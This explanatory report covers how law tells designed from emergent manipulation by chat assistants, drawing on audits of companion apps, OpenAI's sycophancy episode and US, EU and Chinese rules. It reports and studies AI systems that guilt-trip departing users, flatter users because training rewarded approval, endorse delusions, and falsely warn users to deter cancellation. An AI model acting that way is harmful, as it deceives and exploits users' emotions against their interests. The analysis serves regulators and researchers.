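# Telling designed manipulation from unplanned effects of training in chat assistants

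## What manipulation by a chat assistant is, and what "designed" and "emergent" mean

A chat assistant is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants, while Replika and Character.ai are companion apps, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Assistants sometimes influence users in ways that most people would resent in a friend or a salesman, such as flattering them, going along with their delusions or making it awkward to leave. A regulator or court that examines such behaviour has to decide whether the company intended it. This is hard because, for the most part, nobody at the company wrote the sentences in question.

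When a user said it was time to log off, a companion app replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports this reply from an audit of commercial apps. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, ended every conversation with a farewell, and sorted the replies by hand. On five of the apps, between 13.5% (Chai) and 59% (PolyBuzz) of the replies used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, with an average of 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

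The plea could have several different origins. Someone at the company may have written an instruction to keep departing users talking, or included clinging replies in the model's training examples. The company may have trained the model on a score that rose with longer conversations, and pleading may have raised the score. The model may have learned the line from fiction in which lovers talk like this. On an app such as Character.ai, where users can create characters, a user may have made this one needy. De Freitas and colleagues do not settle where such replies come from or whether the apps' designers know how common they are.

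### How an assistant gets its behaviour

The developer first trains a base model on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Staff choose and filter the text, but they have little control over what the model learns from it. Human writing contains plenty of manipulation, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists imitation of it among the ways a system may learn to manipulate without its designers intending it.

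The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on sample conversations that show how the assistant should answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these samples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Somebody therefore decides what "ideal" means, whether by writing the samples, instructing the writers, or accepting a model's output as good enough.

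The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare two answers to the same message and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody writes the assistant's answers for it at this stage, but staff choose the raters' guidelines, the reward signals (any scores that training uses) and how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the assistant's behaviour.

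The finished model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede the user's first message. The operator who writes it may not have trained the model. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, built an experimental companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4. A commercial app can also use another company's model, so explaining the app's behavior may require information from both companies.

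Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff chat with the candidate model, and runs an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing results. Its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Whoever chooses these measures determines what the company learns about the model before launch, and those who approve the launch act on that information. If something goes wrong, an operator can still rewrite the system prompt within hours, much faster than retraining the model.

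### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the other person's scrutiny, and manipulation, which bypasses or degrades their ability to reason. It treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also defines manipulation by its use of vulnerabilities in how people form judgements.

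The plea at the goodbye fits these definitions, and De Freitas and colleagues tested how it works in an experiment. They had 1,161 adults chat with Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered some with a neutral farewell and the rest with one of five tactics copied from the apps. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after the neutral farewell, 0.93 after "I exist solely for you", and 3.60 after a hook about having one more thing to say. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative farewell, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

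Scholars disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. On an influential view it does, because people cannot resist an influence they do not notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since the target may see exactly what is going on and still give in. The goodbye experiment is another case that a definition requiring concealment would miss. Participants who later discussed the experiment on Reddit called the chatbot clingy and possessive, so they had seen through it. Yet more than half of those who kept writing after the "I exist solely for you" line did so politely, as one would with a person.

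### Dark patterns, drawn and generated

An older term for manipulation by software is "dark pattern", which covers designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, against their interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term, and it implied intention from the start. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, distinguishes dark patterns, which a designer crafts carefully using knowledge of psychology, from antipatterns, which result from laziness or mistakes. Deceptive Patterns' *Diving into the world of deception*, a chapter of his later book, reproduces a sign-up form for *Wired* magazine from October 2010. Ticking a box in the first row opted the reader in to marketing messages, ticking one in the second row opted the reader out, and the third and fourth rows repeated the switch. Such a form is hard to produce by accident. The design of a fixed interface is fair evidence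 of its maker's intent, because a person chose where to put every element.

Researchers have never agreed that a dark pattern must be intentional. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions and found that eight required intent on the designer's part and another eight did not mention the designer's role. They put California's privacy act in the first group, although it covers interfaces with "the substantial effect" of impairing a user's choice, which reads more like a test of results. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect". Some researchers still treat intent as central. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns mislead AI agents that browse the web, does so to exclude ordinary bad design.

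The older sense of "dark pattern" is harder to apply to language models. ChatGPT has a pop-up that suggests a break after long use, with "Keep chatting" on a large black button and the way out in small plain text. A designer made that button, but a chatbot's plea when a user says goodbye may not have been designed, and nobody can tell from the words alone. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts as a dark pattern any manipulative or deceptive way of conducting a conversation, "whether intentional or emergent", that leads users to believe, choose or do what they otherwise might not. It lists eleven kinds, including excessive flattery and simulated intimacy, drawn from earlier research and 482 reported incidents. The paper is slightly inconsistent about intent. Its introduction says it will preserve the old focus on manipulative intent, but its working definition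 depends on the observable effect on users, whatever developers intended.

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) take a similar view in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organization. Their May 2026 taxonomy has 37 patterns and covers pleading with users who say goodbye. They write that such patterns may emerge from the system's behaviour without any deliberate intent to deceive. They add that chatbots differ in which patterns they show, and conclude that design choices often underlie the patterns. Some of the 37 had not yet been observed in any chatbot, such as charging users to keep what they already have, because the researchers worked from older taxonomies to what chatbots could do.

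De Freitas and colleagues' argument from differences is sound, because if pleading came with every language model, Flourish would plead too. They also read the clean result at Flourish as support for the idea that design intent (wellness against retention) shapes what an app does. The comparison is too weak to support that, because PolyBuzz's 59% might reflect an order to plead, a training score that happened to favour pleading, or a failure to train away habits that the base model already had. All three are choices of a sort, but they are not equally blameworthy.

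### Four grades of involvement

"Designed" and "emergent" are too coarse to capture that difference. A company that trains its model to bring users back the next day has made a design choice, but it has not asked for guilt trips. A company that finds guilt trips in its logs and leaves them there can truthfully call them emergent, but the term describes only how they began, not why they are still there. It is more useful to sort behaviour into four grades, according to what the company asked for, what it knew and what it could have expected.

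*Instructed behaviour* is behaviour that someone at the company asked for in writing, in a system prompt, a training example or a guideline for raters. Jessie is the clearest example, though from a laboratory, where the researchers chose the sentence and had the chatbot send it. A needy character on Character.ai is also instructed, but by the user who wrote it, and the company's own part still has to be established.

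*Metric-driven behaviour* is behaviour that nobody asked for but results from optimizing a measure the company chose, such as approval or return visits. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example, at least in its origin. The company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.

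*Retained behaviour* is behaviour that a company did not plan but kept after learning of it. Suppose the pleading on one of the five apps began as an accident of fine-tuning. In August 2025, De Freitas and colleagues published a percentage for each app by name. If the company read the paper and left the app unchanged, the pleading has been retained behaviour since then.

*Unforeseen behaviour* is what the company neither asked for nor knew of, and could not reasonably have expected. Fewer cases of manipulation now fit this grade. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system trained on approval, clicks or watch time could raise its score by manipulating people, so a developer who trains on those measures has little basis for calling the result unforeseen. Companies can also look for problems that no user has reported. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI judges that search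 past conversations for users whose mood worsens during the chat.

The same behaviour can move from one grade to another, because the grade depends on what the company asked for and knew, and those can change. In one harmless case, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and training spread the habit to other modes. Rewarding approval, as the GPT-4o update did, gives good reason to expect flattery, but rewarding a nerdy style gives no reason to expect goblins, so the first ones were unforeseen.

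Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI noticed a larger rise in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.4 and traced it to the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired "Nerdy" in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and goblins became more frequent again. If the model had been making pleas to lonely users instead of mentioning goblins, releasing GPT-5.5 would have meant keeping a known form of manipulation, even if only until a fix was ready.

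Retained behaviour can also become instructed behaviour. Developers fine-tune new models on answers from existing ones, so an old model's pleas may be included in a new model's training data. An employee who reads those pleas and approves them as ideal answers has asked, in writing, for the new model to plead. If an automatic filter passes them and nobody reads them, it is much less clear that anyone has asked for pleading.

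### The law's ladder of mental states

Lawyers grade fault by the state of mind behind an act. The levels below apply that scale to a company and its assistant, from most to least blameworthy.

- Purpose: the company wants its assistant to manipulate users.
- Knowledge: the company is practically certain that the assistant will manipulate users, whatever else it is trying to achieve.
- Recklessness: the company is aware of a serious and unjustified risk of manipulation and goes ahead.
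- Negligence: the company overlooks a risk that a reasonable company in its place would have noticed and dealt with.
- Liability without fault: the company answers for the harm even if it took every reasonable care.

The four grades do not match these rungs one to one. Instructed behaviour usually implies purpose, but an instruction to "show that you enjoy the user's company" may have had a harmless aim and produced pleading as a by-product. Metric-driven behaviour looks reckless if staff had discussed the danger beforehand, and negligent if they had not but could have learned of it from published research. Retained behaviour suggests that the company knew, or that it was reckless if it had seen a few cases and never checked how many more there were. Only liability without fault covers behaviour that was truly unforeseen.

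Some writers use the word "intention" too broadly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that one can attribute an intention to an AI system based on the intention of its designers, the product or the user, or based on the system's foreseeable effects. It concedes that the last resembles negligence, and it would be clearer to call it that. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, takes the middle position that human manipulators need not know they are manipulating, so long as they intend to reach some goal and are reckless about the means. This fits a company that sets a target for return visits and does not ask how its assistant meets it.

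### The company's intention and the model's

These rungs all concern people and companies, but researchers also speak of a model's intent, in a different sense. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use the word to separate systematic manipulation from chance output, make no claim about minds or moral status, and state that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. Even this limited definition is difficult to apply. One test they report requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Much of that is hard to establish without access to the model's internal representation of the world. Shi and colleagues decline to ascribe intent to the model and attribute the manipulation to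 design choices and training.

Either intention can exist without the other. Jessie's plea was a fixed sentence sent to every participant in its group, so the researchers intended it and no model planned it. Conversely, a model rewarded in training for return visits might work out that users who feel guilty come back the next day, even if nobody at the company wanted users to feel guilty. An auditor who found that reasoning in the model's output would have good evidence about what the training had rewarded, but would still have to read the company's files to learn what anyone there had asked for or known.

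## What must be proved under dark-pattern and consumer-protection law

A regulator can often win a case about manipulative design without proving that anyone intended to manipulate users, because most consumer-protection rules use an effects test, based on what the design does to users. Intent and knowledge matter more later, when a court decides whether to fine the company and whether its executives are also liable. Some rules cover an assistant's conversation, while others cover only the screens around it, and this difference can matter more than intent.

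### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC, the national consumer-protection agency, can enforce it, although most states have similar laws that individuals can use. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Neither test requires proof of intent. If an assistant falsely tells a subscriber that cancelling will delete her photographs, the company may have deceived her even if nobody there knew the assistant was making that claim.

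The phrase "acts or practices" is broad enough to cover conversation. In January 2025, three organizations filed an FTC complaint about Luka, the maker of Replika. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists fake testimonials and manipulative selling of upgrades among the allegations. A complaint only asks the agency to act, so it does not establish how far the law reaches.

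Emotional pressure that contains no falsehood would have to qualify as unfair, and the injury requirement makes that hard to prove. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough, and the agency usually looks for lost money or a risk to health. A case would be easier to make if a guilt trip kept a user paying for another month than if it kept him chatting for ten more minutes.

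### FTC v. Amazon

The FTC's case over Amazon Prime shows where state of mind does matter. The agency sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon signed people up for Prime without their consent and obstructed those who tried to leave. According to Ballard Spahr's (2024) summary of the complaint, joining took one click, while leaving took six clicks over four screens. Besides section 5, the FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. Regardless of the seller's intent, ROSCA requires it to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

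The main ruling is *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington issued the week before the trial. Judge John Chun did not have to consider anyone's intentions when he found that Amazon had broken the first requirement, because screenshots showed it taking billing details on one page and disclosing the terms on the next.

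The judge left it to the jury to decide whether Amazon's cancellation process, known internally as Iliad, was simple. A customer who pressed "End Membership" still had to confirm the decision on three more pages. The FTC had data showing that many people who entered Iliad but stayed subscribed used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Amazon had evidence that customers could find, understand and finish the process, and that other subscription services had similar ones. The evidence the judge counted against simplicity included an internal document that gave the project's goal as improving Amazon's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel". The violation did not require intent, but evidence of intent helped to prove it, presumably because a process built to keep people is likely to be hard to finish.

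The FTC did have to prove knowledge to obtain civil penalties. A company must have broken the rule with "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" that the practice was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. Implied knowledge depends on what a reasonable person in the company's position would have known, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its staff never thought about the matter. It can still argue that it misunderstood the law.

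The FTC had three pieces of evidence that Amazon knew about the practice: a document with the words "sign up without knowing they did" about customers, another that called unwanted enrolment "an unspoken cancer", and an employee's statement that by 2015 Amazon knew customers found the process "deceiving". As evidence that Amazon knew the law, the FTC pointed to an early submission in which Amazon described its processes in ROSCA's terms. Amazon's employees testified that few customers joined by accident and that they themselves had thought the processes lawful. The judge sent the question of Amazon's knowledge to the jury as well.

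To hold executives personally liable, the FTC had to show that they took part in the practice or had authority to control it. It also had to show that they knew of the misrepresentations, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or knew that fraud was highly probable and avoided finding out. It did not have to show intent to defraud. The judge held that Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, who ran Prime, would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon, since both had received repeated reports of customers' problems. The judge rejected their argument that they had not been in charge when the processes were set up, because accepting it would let someone run an unlawful scheme for years and escape liability by pointing to whoever started it. An executive can therefore be liable for what this report calls retained behaviour. The judge left the liability of a third executive, who had been less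 involved with Prime, to the jury.

Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, two days after opening arguments, so the jury never decided any of this. The company agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation affected 35 million people, and says Amazon's staff knowingly discussed unlawful practices. But Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt. The case is a good guide to what evidence of knowledge looks like, but it produced no final finding that Amazon knew it was breaking the law.

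Amazon's employees designed the confusing pages and wrote down their purpose. If an assistant learned by itself to obstruct cancellation, there would be no equivalent of the Iliad document, but a court could infer the company's knowledge from chat logs, complaints and cancellation figures. A company that let its model handle cancellations and never checked the results would struggle to argue that it could not have known. A slow fix can also be evidence of knowledge. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the label on a misleading button to "Continue to Cancel", but American customers did not get the new label until October 2022.

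### California's rule on intent

California has the clearest written rule on intent, although it covers a narrow area. Title 11, section 7004 of the state's regulations fills in the state privacy act's definition of a dark pattern. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. The business's intent is "not determinative" but is "a factor to be considered".

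Under the regulation, an interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not mean it to impair choice but knows that it does and fails to remedy it. The regulation therefore covers retained behaviour. Deliberate ignorance of the effect may also count against the business. Cozen O'Connor's *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority* quotes Michael Macko, an enforcement official at the California Privacy Protection Agency, as saying that dark patterns "aren't about intent, they're about effect". This fairly describes the minimum the agency must prove, but it omits that intent can still carry weight.

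Section 7004 applies only to how a business takes privacy requests and obtains consent to use personal data, so it does not cover a companion app that begs a user to keep chatting. If a business gets consent through a dark pattern, the consent is void. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rule. There is a good argument that the regulation also applies when users must ask the assistant itself to delete their data and it talks them out of it, because the conversation is then the method of making the request. The question is open, since the regulation's examples mostly concern buttons, links and menus.

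### The AI Act: "the objective, or the effect"

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A companion provision covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

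According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the word "effect" was added to the original proposal and extends the ban to distortion that nobody intended. But the techniques must still be deceptive or "purposefully" manipulative, and a company could argue that a technique nobody chose cannot be purposeful.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) answer this argument in the regulator's favour. They recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques by itself, from training data full of manipulation or by gaming human feedback during RLHF, which closely describes metric-driven behaviour. They treat the ban as covering such a system even if its provider did not intend the manipulation. Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025) points out that the guidelines are not binding. A court could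 therefore read "purposefully" more strictly.

Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, nobody may presume that a company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion came from factors outside the system that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. This would not help a company much if the model acquired the tendency in training, because the tendency is then part of the system itself. The recital adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

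*Manipulation and the AI Act* proposes another way around the problem, which would let foreseeable effects stand in for intention. The paper argues that chatbot makers can readily foresee trouble when they launch a product. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing Nazi propaganda, and Meta spent thousands of hours testing its celebrity chatbots for bad behaviour before launching them in 2023. The paper adds that companies profit from keeping users engaged. The argument is weak proof of purpose, because a company can foresee an effect, test for it and sincerely try to prevent it, and neither example concerns manipulation. A memo predicting that a particular reward signal would teach the model to make users feel guilty would be much better evidence.

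The harm threshold is likely to exclude more cases than the argument over intent. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An unwanted month's subscription would rarely meet this threshold. *Manipulation and the AI Act* discusses the much graver case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. According to press reports, the chatbot had reinforced his despair about the climate and told him they would live together in heaven. The paper acknowledges that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent such harm when each conversation seems insignificant.

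National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and the Commission's AI Office has powers over assistants whose provider also made the underlying model. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Other European law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act sets no minimum level of harm. It forbids online platforms from designing, organizing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't require proof of intent, because an effect on users' choices is enough. The Act's definition of an interface includes any software, so conversation may well count as one.

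However, many assistants may not be online platforms. An online platform stores what its users provide and disseminates it to the public, whereas a conversation with an assistant is normally private. Character.ai, where people publish characters for others to use, fits the definition better than ChatGPT does when it answers a question. If ChatGPT's search function were classified as a search engine, other duties under the Act would apply, but article 25 would not. Article 25 also does not apply to conduct already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. National coordinators enforce the article, together with the Commission for the largest platforms.

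The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful for anything that affects payment. It bans misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take a commercial decision, such as keeping a subscription, that they would not otherwise take. It applies to a trader's communications in any medium. National authorities and courts enforce the directive. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, they consider factors such as onerous obstacles the trader puts in the way of ending a contract.

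Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make it hard for a company to defend itself by saying that its assistant made something up. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave the wrong end date for a billing period to a customer who wanted to cancel. The Court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was unintentional and affected only one person. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised exclusive access to certain hotels because the hotels had promised it, but the hotels broke their promises. The Court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader has taken professional care.

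Both cases were about false information. A plea with no false statement would have to be aggressive to breach the directive, meaning it involves harassment, coercion or undue influence. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. A companion app may well hold such power over a user who has fallen in love with it, but this would be a new use of the rule.

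The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal imposes no duties until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a law.

### Laws written for chatbots

Legislators have begun to write rules for companion chatbots, some of which name the tactics they forbid. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which is now in force. A July 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly described a version that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The final law is milder. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that it lacks the restrictions on manipulative engagement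 techniques that those two states adopted. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person might be misled, to remind known minors to take breaks, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay when they say goodbye does not in itself break this law. Users injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

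California has since gone further on children's use. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. An operator that knows a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors, must take "reasonable measures" to prevent manipulative engagement techniques. One of the law's eight examples is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. De Freitas and colleagues recorded almost exactly this conduct. The clause does not mention anyone's purpose.

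Three of the other examples do seem to require proof of purpose. They cover excessive praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, outputs "designed to" promote isolation or dependence, and statements "designed to" discourage breaks. When a model has composed the sentence, it is unclear who designed it. A court could look for a purpose at the company or consider what effect the sentence would ordinarily have. Requiring a purpose at the company would exempt most metric-driven flattery, although the same flattery would be covered if it came from an employee's script.

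Under either reading, a single bad reply does not automatically break the Washington law. The law requires the operator to take reasonable measures, which is close to a negligence standard. A case would therefore depend on whether the operator tested for the behaviour, monitored for it and acted on what it found. Both the state's attorney general and private individuals can sue under Washington's Consumer Protection Act.

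Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day, separates purpose from output more clearly. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to take reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximizing time spent. The next clause covers messages that appeal to guilt or sympathy when a user wants to leave, whatever the operator's purpose. Both clauses protect users whom the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors. Injured users can sue, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains.

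The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) observes that California and Washington define a companion by what the system can do, so their laws could cover tutors and general-purpose assistants. Oregon's narrower definition requires features such as memory of earlier sessions and unprompted emotional questions.

China's draft measures on human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, address both goals and outcomes. They would forbid providers to make dependence or psychological control of users a design goal, or to use emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions. A provider of emotional companionship would also have to let users leave easily and stop the service when they ask. Proving a breach of the ban on certain design goals would require evidence of what the company intended, while a log of one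 conversation could show that the chatbot obstructed a user's exit.

### An assistant that learned to discourage cancelling

Suppose a company sells an assistant by monthly subscription, and users can cancel only by telling the assistant. The company trains it on users' approval. Without anyone expecting it, the assistant learns to answer cancellation requests with a sad goodbye and a false warning that the user's saved conversations will be deleted that night. It processes the cancellation only if the user asks again. The behavior begins in March. In April a support worker reports it to managers, who do nothing about it until July.

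The false warning is the easiest part to deal with, because it is deceptive under section 5 and misleading under the EU directive from the first day in March, whatever anyone knew. Because users have to ask twice, cancelling also may not be "simple" under ROSCA. The April report makes civil penalties much easier to obtain, because from then on managers actually know of the practice. To obtain penalties for March, the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable company would have checked.

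The table assumes that the assistant both sounded sad and gave a false warning. If it only sounded sad and said nothing false, the case would be harder to prove almost everywhere. Adults would have to rely on ROSCA, on unfairness or on the European rule against aggressive practices. Users known to be minors in Washington and Oregon would be better protected from January 2027, because those states' laws describe this behaviour.

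| Rule | Does intention matter? | Does it reach conversation? | Who enforces it? | Does it cover the example? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | No | Yes | FTC | Yes, for the false warning |
| ROSCA | Not for a violation; civil penalties require actual or implied knowledge | Yes, if users sign up or cancel that way | FTC, among others | Probably; penalties are likelier for conduct after April |
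| California, section 7004 | One factor among several | Possibly, for privacy requests and consent only | Privacy agency, attorney general | No, unless the user is also making a privacy request |
| EU AI Act, article 5(1)(a) | An effect is enough, but "purposefully" is open to argument | Yes | National authorities, AI Office | Unlikely, because the harm is too small |
| Digital Services Act, article 25 | No | Probably, but only on online platforms | National coordinators, Commission | Probably not |
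| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | Yes | National authorities and courts | Yes, for the false warning; possibly for the sad goodbye |
| California SB 243 | No | Yes, but it has no general ban on manipulation | Injured users | No |
| Washington HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Unclear for three of the eight examples; the duty is to take reasonable measures | Yes | Attorney general, private individuals | The sad goodbye, for minors, if the company lacked reasonable measures |
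| Oregon SB 1546 (from January 2027) | Yes for reward schemes, no for guilt at goodbye | Yes | Injured users | The sad goodbye, for minors, if the company lacked reasonable measures |
| China's draft measures (December 2025) | Yes for design goals, no for obstructing exit | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Possibly, if the assistant offers emotional companionship |

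## What must be proved in tort and product-liability suits

An injured user, or the family of one who has died, can sue for damages under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In the United States this is mostly state law, so the details vary. California law matters most here because many of the chatbot suits are pending there. A plaintiff usually brings several claims at once, and each requires a different state of mind on the company's part. Arguing that nobody asked for the behaviour and that it emerged in training is therefore a good defence to some claims but almost useless against others.

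Suppose an assistant trained on users' approval has learned to agree with people's fears, though nobody at the company wanted it to. A man tells it that his neighbours are poisoning his food. It replies that his reasoning is sound, and he stops eating and ends up in hospital.

### Strict liability for a defective design

Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, however careful it was. California juries can find a design defective under either of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, which other states call risk-utility, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the design's advantages and the cost of a safer one. Once the plaintiff shows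 that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, the plaintiff must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits and must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the company could practicably have sold.

A company cannot defeat a claim under the consumer-expectations test by showing that the harmful behavior emerged in training. Ordinary consumers expect an assistant not to tell a frightened man that his food is poisoned, even though they have no expectations about the reward signals used to train it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI.

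The defence is more useful when the plaintiff has to identify a better design. According to the National Law Review, AI developers may argue that no "specific, pinpointable programming" produces a given output, so the usual tests for a defective design may not fit. But a plaintiff can propose an alternative to the company's design choices, such as giving less weight to thumbs-up clicks or adding a filter for signs of psychosis, without identifying the code responsible. A competitor's product can show that the alternative is practical. For example, Flourish, the wellness app that never pleaded with departing users, would be useful evidence against an app that did.

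The plaintiff would still have to show that the alternative design would probably have prevented his injury. That is difficult with a model that answers the same message differently on different days, since a retrained version might also have agreed with him. His case is therefore harder to prove when the behavior was an unplanned effect of training, but the company can still be liable.

### Failure to warn

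A manufacturer may also be liable for selling a product without adequate warnings. In California, the strict-liability version of this claim covers risks the company knew about or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The negligence version depends on whether a reasonable company would have given a warning.

Under both versions, a company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the behaviour, but not merely because the behaviour was unplanned. It has been hard to argue that the general risk is unknowable since Carroll and colleagues warned about training on approval in 2023. Once the company receives complaints, it also knows about the particular behaviour.

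### Negligence and gross negligence

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed him a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and thereby caused his injury. The kind of injury must also have been foreseeable. If the company could have foreseen that an assistant rewarded for pleasing people would agree with delusions, it did not have to foresee the exact sentence about the neighbours.

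The four grades of involvement matter most in negligence claims. A company has a complete defence if the behaviour was unforeseen. Its defence is weak if the behaviour was metric-driven, because the company chose the metric and could have tested what the model was learning from it. The defence is even weaker if the company retained the behaviour.

Gross negligence is a failure to take even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. It matters mainly because companies often use their terms of service to have users waive claims, and California courts generally refuse to enforce such waivers against claims of gross negligence. If the manipulation was unplanned, the company can often defeat a gross negligence claim by showing that it ran serious tests, even if they missed the behaviour. A company that saw the behaviour in its tests and launched anyway has a much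 weaker defence.

### Fraud and punitive damages

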